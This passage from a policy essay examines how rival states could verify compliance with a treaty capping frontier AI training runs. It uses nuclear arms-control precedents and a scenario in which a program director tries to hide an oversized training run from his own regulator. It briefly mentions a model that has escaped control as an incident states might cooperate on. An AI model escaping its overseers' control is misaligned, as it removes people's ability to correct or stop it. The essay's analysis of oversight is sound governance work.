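| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Companies | DOE | Yes, unless DOE becomes the developer |
| FRONTIER Act | Companies | A Commerce Department official and licensed private verifiers | Yes |
| ARI | Companies | Government examiners, perhaps joined later by private ones | Yes |
| OpenAI's plan | Companies | CAISI, plus yearly private audits | Mostly, though companies would help write the tests |

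Hastings-Woodhouse considered some outside scrutiny of her project. The GAO could audit it, and a special inspector general, like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan, could do the internal audit. Inspectors general can legally read agency records and subpoena information.

The plans for regulating companies separate developer from judge more clearly, but they might not cover a government program. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* summarizes that bill as covering AI "in interstate and foreign commerce", much like the Hawley-Blumenthal wording. Senator Maria Cantwell's October framework would have a federal standards agency set the rules and both government and private testers examine the models, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Her framework is also aimed at companies, and it leaves enforcement for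 later negotiation.

None of these bills seemed close to passing in the autumn of 2026. Senate negotiators had discussed a draft that would let the government block unsafe models, with appeals to federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), but they disagreed about who should run the tests. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported the deadlock on September 29. Hawley and Blumenthal were also pressing for a vote on their bill, while Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

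### An unreported run

Suppose State A has an inside office, a regulator and an auditor. The director of its AI program learns that State B may be preparing a large training run in secret. He wants to start his own run of 2 × 10^26 operations without notifying State B.

State A's law requires a registration number from the regulator for any run expected to pass 10^25 operations. If the director registers the run honestly, the regulator will ask for a copy of the notice to State B. If he has engineers disguise it as many small jobs, the resident inspectors will see 30,000 chips doing work that no registration covers. Those chips would perform 10^25 operations in less than ten days, so the inspectors would have almost three months to object before the total reached 10^26. The engineers and the technicians who schedule the chips would also know about the disguised run, and any of them could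 report it to the regulator or the auditor.

The regulator would then order a 72-hour stop. It would not have to judge whether State B was cheating, because the invented treaty allows a run of this size as long as State A gives notice. Once the foreign ministry sent the notice, the regulator could lift the order, and the director would keep his model but could no longer keep it secret.

His suspicion might still be correct, so someone should examine it. Hastings-Woodhouse would keep the people who track rivals separate from the people who build the AI, since developers could exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. She notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the project's lack of caution largely on mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress. If State A's intelligence service found good evidence, the government could confront State B or withdraw from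 the treaty openly. If both directors instead acted on suspicion alone, each would be doing what the other suspected.

State A's president could overrule the regulator and let the run continue in secret. The law could require him to sign an order giving his reasons and send it within 48 hours to the auditor and a few leaders of the legislature. The US president must already follow a similar process for covert operations, approving each one in writing and informing the intelligence committees in Congress, or only eight leaders in exceptional cases. In State A, the president's order would lift the stop but would not create a certificate. The regulator would list the certificate as suspended without saying why, and the legislative leaders could try to cut off funding.

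If the president dismissed the regulator's members, it would lose its quorum, and the automatic rule would stop the run once the grace period ended. He could tell the engineers to carry on, but they would risk prosecution. No law can stop a president whom the engineers, the guards and the legislature will all obey, but this one would at least force him to involve many people who could refuse to help or disclose what he was doing.

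### Leaks, delay and dependence on the program

Each overseer is another person who could betray secrets. If 5,000 people worked on the program, 300 inspectors would add 6 percent to that number. If only 50 people knew a particular method, sharing it with ten inspectors would add 20 percent. The regulator can limit the risk by keeping the inspectors who count operations away from the methods behind the model. Poneman describes how the Idaho National Laboratory assigns separate teams of scientists, under strict confidentiality, to help competing reactor companies. Excluding overseers would not remove the danger, since insiders can also betray secrets, as Klaus Fuchs did when he gave the Soviet Union designs for the atomic bomb while working as a Manhattan Project scientist.

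Whether a strong overseer would make State A lose a race depends on what the overseer has to approve. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that her safeguards would delay AGI, because nobody yet knows how to demonstrate that much more capable models are safe. A treaty regulator has a narrower job and could do much of it while engineers prepared a training run. A delay of a few days could still matter if State A's lead were only a few weeks, and a long fight over appointments could cause a much longer delay. The president could limit the damage by using his override, which would keep the program going but lose it its certificate.

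Dependence on the program for talent is harder to solve. If the government had brought the leading companies' researchers into one project, most of the people qualified to inspect it would have worked there. Hastings-Woodhouse names METR, Redwood Research and Far AI as sources of independent experts, but those groups could not easily supply hundreds of inspectors. ARI would eventually let private firms do some of the work. It would pay them through a fund the regulator controls and cap the share of income a firm could earn from any one developer. A single national program would be the only developer to inspect, so the cap would be unworkable.

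ARI would also restrict moves between examiners and developers, though strict limits would shrink an already small pool of candidates. State A could recruit from the program but pay departing inspectors to wait two years before going back. If 20 inspectors left each year, it would be paying 40 people at once, at a cost of $20 million a year. Many good candidates would still refuse, because two years away from frontier AI would leave them badly out of date. The regulator might have to hire some people who hoped to return to the program, and keep them off decisions about their former teams.

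## Whether a rival state would believe a domestic regulator

State A's regulator and auditor might be honest, but State B would still need a reason to think so. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) quotes Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who compared the agency's work to an elevator company's regular inspections. If a sign announced that the building's owner had done the inspecting, he said, "maybe there wouldn't be the same credibility".

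### Why a rival might believe it

With a regulator and an auditor in place, more people would have to stay silent to hide a violation, and those people have different employers. State A's program director can threaten the careers of his engineers, but not those of auditors who work for the legislature.

Officials do sometimes report their own country. In 2004 South Korean officials preparing a fuller declaration for the IAEA learned that scientists at a government laboratory had secretly enriched uranium four years earlier, and the government told the agency. It had good reasons to confess, since IAEA inspectors were about to get wider access to the country's laboratories and the scientists had made only about a fifth of a gram, far too little for a bomb.

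Legislators can expose what the executive would prefer to hide, as senators did when they obtained the record of the missile defense negotiations. The political scientist Kenneth Schultz argued in 1998 that an opposition party makes a democracy's threats more believable, because it would gain by revealing a bluff. By the same logic, State B could be somewhat reassured if State A's opposition leaders had read the regulator's files and raised no objection.

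A domestic body also leaves records that foreign inspectors can test years later. South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and accepted full IAEA inspection in 1991. Inspectors compared its enrichment plant's operating records with the uranium it declared and found them broadly consistent. In 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium once, but inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times.

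State A's regulator could allow similar checks by sending State B a hash of each day's training log, which would not reveal the log's contents. If State B later gained the right to read the log, it could confirm that nobody had altered it since it was hashed, but not that it was complete at that point.

Finally, a president who overrules the regulator may be punished politically at home. Political scientists call this an audience cost, a term James Fearon introduced in 1994 for the domestic penalty leaders face when they publicly commit to something and then back down. The penalty depends on what the audience wants. American senators defended the narrow reading of the missile defense treaty partly to protect their own authority, but if most legislators wanted to win an AI race, they might reward a president for breaking the limit.

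### Do such bodies cause compliance?

In 2000 Beth Simmons studied an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments abroad. Governments that had formally accepted the rule were less likely to impose restrictions than those that had not. Countries with a strong rule of law also complied more often, which supports the idea that domestic institutions help with compliance.

But the governments that accept a rule may be the ones that already intended to follow it. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned in 1996 that high compliance often means only that states promised little more than they would have done anyway. In 2005 Jana von Stein reanalyzed the monetary data to account for this and concluded that most of the apparent effect came from differences between the governments that signed and those that didn't. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied that some effect remained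 when they compared similar countries.

Scholars in this dispute ask whether a regulator makes a government comply. State B mainly wants to know whether State A is complying, so if only honest governments created strong regulators, it could treat a strong regulator in State A as evidence of compliance even if the regulator did nothing.

A domestic regulator would not reassure a rival state for long. If a treaty required both states to create one, a dishonest government would do so too, so having a regulator would no longer distinguish honest governments from dishonest ones. An honest government might also be replaced by one that wanted to cheat.

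Evidence about enforcement is more encouraging. Trager and colleagues cite 2022 research by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that international agreements with enforcement provisions tied to trade and finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. The research compared treaties, not domestic regulators, but it suggests that State B should ask both how independent a regulator is and what happens after it finds a violation.

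### Why a rival might doubt it

The Soviet germ weapons program is the strongest evidence against assuming that a secret will leak if enough people know it. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded a secret program that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments got their first detailed inside account only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Many of his colleagues believed the Americans had a similar program. People in State A who thought State B was cheating could easily think it their duty to stay silent.

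A government may also be slow to learn the truth about its own programs. In 1983 American satellites photographed a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the missile defense treaty did not allow one. Soviet officials claimed for years that it was for tracking spacecraft. In October 1989, six years after the Americans had spotted it, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted the violation and complained that the leadership had needed four years to establish the facts.

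Secrecy law would discourage State A's inspectors from telling State B about a hidden training run, because they could be prosecuted for espionage even if the treaty had required State A to give notice of the run. State A could pass a law allowing the head of the regulator to send State B one prescribed message, that the certificate is no longer valid. But the president who ordered the run could also order the official not to send it.

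Most of all, State B would doubt that any agency would report its own country's decisive advantage. The South Korean officials admitted to a laboratory experiment with no military value. An official who found a secret model far ahead of anything in State B would give up much more by reporting it, and might believe that doing so would endanger the country.

The more State B stands to lose if State A cheats, the more confident it must also be that State A is complying. Suppose State B gains one unit from the treaty if State A complies and loses L units if State A cheats. State B should stay in the treaty only if its confidence that State A is complying exceeds L / (1 + L). That threshold is 95 percent if L is 19 and 99 percent if L is 99. In the earlier example, two independent bodies brought State B's confidence to about 96 percent, which is enough if L is 19 but not if L is 99.

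### Who oversees AI in China

China's lead AI regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), according to *AI Safety in China #24*. The CAC shares its leaders and staff with the office of a Communist Party commission that Xi Jinping chairs. Several other bodies regulate, test or speak for Chinese AI.

| Body | Work on AI | Ties to the state and to developers |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Writes and enforces the main rules | The Party controls it directly |
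| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Promotes and regulates the industry | Part of the government |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Tests models | Belongs to the industry ministry |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Test models | The state backs both, and both have built models |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Represents China abroad and advises the government | A network of existing institutions, including units of the industry ministry |
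| Ministry of State Security | Assesses threats to national security | The country's main civilian intelligence agency |

Chinese officials describe CnAISDA as their counterpart to the British and American testing institutes. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that CnAISDA did not test models itself. Some of its members did, though the quality of their tests was sometimes unclear. Its leaders credibly claimed government support, but its exact relationship to the government was ambiguous. Singer, Elmgren and Guest thought that Beijing backed it mainly to take part in international discussions. It does include scientists who are sincerely worried about catastrophic risks.

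China's industry ministry has a conflict of interest much like the Atomic Energy Commission's, because it promotes AI companies and also houses people who test their models. Private developers also have ties to the state. Chinese companies with enough Party members must host a Party branch, and in 2021 a state fund bought a 1 percent stake and a board seat in a ByteDance subsidiary.

Chinese regulators have focused on the content that models produce. The 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and to block content that incites subversion, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*. The rules do not cover models withheld from the Chinese public, so they would not apply to a frontier model that a national program built for internal use.

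Chinese officials paid more attention to severe risks in 2026. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that the authorities were building a safety benchmark for AI models in July. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to control AI risks, according to *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (China Daily, 2026). The same month the government issued the third version of its AI safety framework, which *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (China Daily, 2026) describes as a set of principles.

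This attention could fade. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces four periods of Chinese AI policy since 2017. The leadership first left companies largely alone, then cracked down on them, then loosened the rules to revive growth, and then faced a new choice after the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. American policy has swung too, but China has no court or opposition party that can slow such changes.

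China has one powerful domestic overseer, the Party's discipline commission, which places its own inspectors inside ministries and state companies. These inspectors answer to the commission, not to the managers they watch, and Party investigators have ended the careers of ministers and generals. A similar team inside a Chinese AI program might well catch a director who disobeyed Xi, but it wouldn't help a foreign government if Xi himself had approved the treaty violation.

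Some evaluation in China takes place outside the government. Concordia AI, a Beijing safety group, runs a platform that monitors the risks of frontier models. According to an August 2026 headline in the group's *AI Safety in China*, several models had crossed a key risk threshold. The group can publish unwelcome results about models that outsiders can use, but it could not examine a secret one.

### What each side could accept from the other

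Neither the United States nor China has an institution with both technical skill and authority. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* calls this the "expertise-authority gap". American evaluators at the Commerce Department could test models but not control their release, while the security agencies had more authority but less testing experience. China had no body clearly empowered to evaluate frontier risks. An earlier AI dialogue between the two countries, held in Geneva in May 2024, lapsed after the US administration changed, partly because the diplomats and White House staff who ran it had no such institutions to support them.

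American officials would have little reason to accept a Chinese regulator's claim to be independent of the Party. They could still treat its certificate as a formal commitment by the leadership, since Beijing could not easily blame a company for a violation that a Party-controlled office had denied. They could also use any facts from the regulator that they could check, such as a list of data centers to compare with chip sales and satellite photographs.

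Chinese officials would probably learn more from disputes involving an American regulator than from its certificates of compliance. They can read audits, court filings and the letters that the nuclear weapons safety board publishes when the Department of Energy refuses it information. They also know that the Supreme Court has weakened such regulators and that the White House planned to bring senior AI evaluators onto its own staff. They might reasonably expect Congress to overlook a violation that put the United States ahead of China.

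A treaty could not rely mainly on institutions that only one side has. American journalists and legislators would give Beijing a fair chance of learning about an American violation, but Washington would have no comparable way to learn about a Chinese one. An American president could reasonably refuse those terms, and Beijing would be unlikely to sign a text that called its institutions inferior.

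The two states could instead accept equal physical inspections and treat their domestic regulators as a supplement. A more ambitious treaty might let each state choose between having a regulator that publishes every refusal of access and accepting more foreign inspections. Both would follow the same rule, although they would probably choose differently. The weakness of this idea is that the state with more to hide would have to admit more foreign inspectors.

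American and Chinese evaluators could start building trust without a treaty. A team from each country could test whether the same openly downloadable model helps users make biological weapons, then seal their results before exchanging them. Asia Society suggests that chemical, biological and nuclear risks might be the easiest early subject for technical exchange, because neither government wants others to gain such capabilities. This test would show whether the teams were competent, but not whether either would report a secret model in its own country.

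### Observers, joint teams and shared equipment

Rivals have let each other's inspectors live beside secret military plants. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, up to 30 American inspectors stayed outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They checked what left the plants but did not inspect how it was made. The Americans remained at Votkinsk until 2009 under a later treaty.

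State B's observers might stay outside the rooms where State A trains its models and watch the regulator at work. They could choose which part of the logged training the regulator's inspectors rerun, watch the inspectors seal the power meters, and attend the interviews in which inspectors report being refused access. This would protect most of the program's methods, and it would make the regulator's independence easier to judge because State B could see how the regulator behaves instead of inferring its independence from a statute.

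Joint teams can settle disputes over measurement. A 1974 treaty limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The United States estimated the size of Soviet explosions from seismic waves, but the rock at the main Soviet site transmitted those waves better than the rock in Nevada. A scale based on Nevada tests therefore overstated the size of Soviet ones, and some American officials thought the Soviets had probably exceeded the limit. In 1988 each country used its own equipment to measure an explosion at the other's test site. The treaty entered into force in 1990 with new rules for measuring tests on site.

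A limit of 10^26 operations could produce the same kind of dispute if State B estimated the size of training runs from electricity use. A joint team could run a computation of known size in State A's data center and record how much electricity it used. State B could then use that measurement to correct its estimates for State A's chips. The team would need to repeat this when State A installed new chips.

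Shared equipment raises a different problem, because if State A tests a measuring device alone, State B may suspect that State A's engineers altered it, and vice versa. Harack and colleagues point out that no sequence of separate checks solves this, so both sides must examine the device together in a building they both control. They suggest putting a data center for sensitive checks in a neutral country. Each state might reserve the right to erase or destroy the machines there if it feared a physical attack on the site. Some of the security problems such a center would face still have no published solutions.

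A neutral data center could also discourage states from leaving the treaty. If each state gradually moved some of its AI chips there, a state that withdrew would lose the use of the chips it had moved. Harack and colleagues see this as a way for governments to reassure each other step by step. But a government that expected a decisive race might be the least willing to put its chips at risk.

### Certifying the regulator

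Trager and colleagues propose that an International AI Organization certify countries instead of companies, checking whether each country has adopted common rules and can enforce them. In one version, a national regulator would license companies that train large models, models trained with more than 10^24 operations, and data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The regulator would inspect the companies itself, so foreign officials would learn fewer trade secrets.

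Countries in the arrangement would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified places, and might refuse to sell chips to those places. The proposal would also make these restrictions a condition of certification. Treaty enforcement usually fails because each government wants another to take on the burden of punishing a violator. Under this plan the penalties would already be in domestic law, so governments would have to act together to avoid imposing them.

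The plan draws on international bodies that monitor aviation, shipping and money laundering. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) notes that some of these bodies check whether countries enforce rules as well as whether they adopt them. Checking enforcement would matter a great deal for AI. IAEA reviewers judged Japan's nuclear regulator effectively independent four years before Fukushima. Certifiers should therefore test State A's regulator by asking its inspectors to enter a data center at an hour's notice and seeing whether the program lets them in.

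Certification fits a national AI program poorly in other ways. Trager and colleagues exclude AI that a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defense or intelligence, because they expect agreement on military systems to take longer. Certification might cover an openly civilian program, but it would not cover a secret one. The trade penalties would also be weak against the United States or China, because other countries depend heavily on their markets.

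*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also proposes a system, in which an international agency would monitor compliance with standards directly. The agency would begin with remote checks that use cryptography to protect secrets, and governments might later admit its auditors to their data centers. This would give State B evidence that did not come only from State A's officials, but State A would have to give foreigners much closer access to its program.

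### How Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil have gone further than any other pair of rivals in letting each other's experts inspect sensitive facilities. Since 1991 they have jointly run the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which checks that neither country diverts nuclear material to weapons. Dunlap (2022), in *ABACC to the future*, calls it the only two-country agency of its kind in the world.

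Argentina and Brazil both had military governments in the 1970s and early 1980s, and both were building advanced nuclear programs without renouncing the bomb. They settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná River in 1979 and agreed to cooperate on nuclear energy in 1980. Elected governments took over in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985. Presidents Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney then visited each other's enrichment plants, which the countries had developed in secret.

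Engineers did much of the preparation for ABACC. In the mid-1980s, a joint technical group began meeting monthly, alternating between Argentina and Brazil, to design a common system for tracking nuclear material. Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues (2021), in *30 years of ABACC*, describe the agency as the result of this longer process of building confidence. The two governments signed the agreement creating it on July 18, 1991.

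Argentine and Brazilian experts inspect facilities in each other's countries. Most work in their own country's nuclear sector and serve ABACC only during inspections, so they know the technology well and may work in plants similar to those they inspect. The countries share the agency's costs equally and sometimes analyze each other's samples. In 2020 ABACC carried out 114 inspections at the two countries' 77 nuclear sites. Its yearly budget was about $5 million, a thirtieth of the staff cost assumed earlier for an AI compliance body.

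Argentina and Brazil also accepted outside inspection. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, describes a four-party agreement that gives the IAEA its own role alongside ABACC and the two governments. This protects other countries in case the two governments cover for each other.

Two ABACC directors, Orpet Peixoto and Sonia Fernández Moreno, told Dunlap that the agency had been possible because the two countries had compatible technical systems, their political and military leaders had built up trust, and both were willing to accept strict inspections. Neither country was far ahead of the other, which made the bargain easier. The new civilian presidents may also have welcomed inspection because Brazil's armed forces had run a secret nuclear program, and outside inspectors made that harder to repeat.

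Secrecy caused a dispute even in this favorable case. In 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see its uranium centrifuges in full, to protect their design. The two sides eventually agreed on a way for inspectors to account for the uranium without fully seeing the machines. A treaty that counted training operations could use the same compromise and keep the methods behind a model secret.

The United States and China lack most of the conditions that helped Argentina and Brazil. Dunlap describes the South American neighbors as "rivals rather than mortal enemies", and both were giving up a weapon that neither had built. State A and State B would want to keep their most capable AI and limit only its next steps. Cross-inspection would also be more dangerous for them, because an engineer from State B's program might learn a training method in an afternoon and use it at home. They could adopt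 the monthly technical meetings and the equal budget long before they were ready to exchange inspectors.

### Which facts need the rival's own means

State A's regulator is most useful for establishing facts about work State A has already declared. If State A might be hiding work altogether, State B needs its own evidence.

| Question | What State A's regulator can establish | What State B needs for itself |
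|---|---|---|
| How large was a declared training run? | Its size, from raw logs and repeated segments | Meters or a repeat of the work on equipment it trusts |
| Did the program test the right model in time? | The model's identity and the dates of testing and first use | A say in the tests and a secure place to run some of them |
| What happened in an incident? | The cause and the damage, often before anyone else could | Intelligence in case State A says nothing |
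| Is there a secret data center? | Only that it found none in the places and records open to it | Satellites, chip sales records, informants and a right to visit suspicious sites |
| Does the regulator still have access? | A public count of refusals and vacancies | Regular contact with the inspectors |
| Do State A's leaders still mean to comply? | Very little | Its own political judgment |

The two states can cooperate most easily on incidents, because State A may want help with a stolen model or one that has escaped control. Cooperation is hardest on secret training runs, and State B should not rely mainly on a domestic regulator for protection against them.

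The two kinds of evidence would be most useful together in a dispute. Suppose State B's satellites show a data center giving off a lot of heat during a month when State A declared no training. The heat alone would not tell State B whether the chips were training a model or answering users' questions. State A's regulator could produce the logs, whose hashes State B already held, and let a joint team rerun a few segments that State B chose. If the chips had only been answering questions, the two governments could settle the matter in days. If State A refused to open the logs, State B would have a specific reason to demand a visit.
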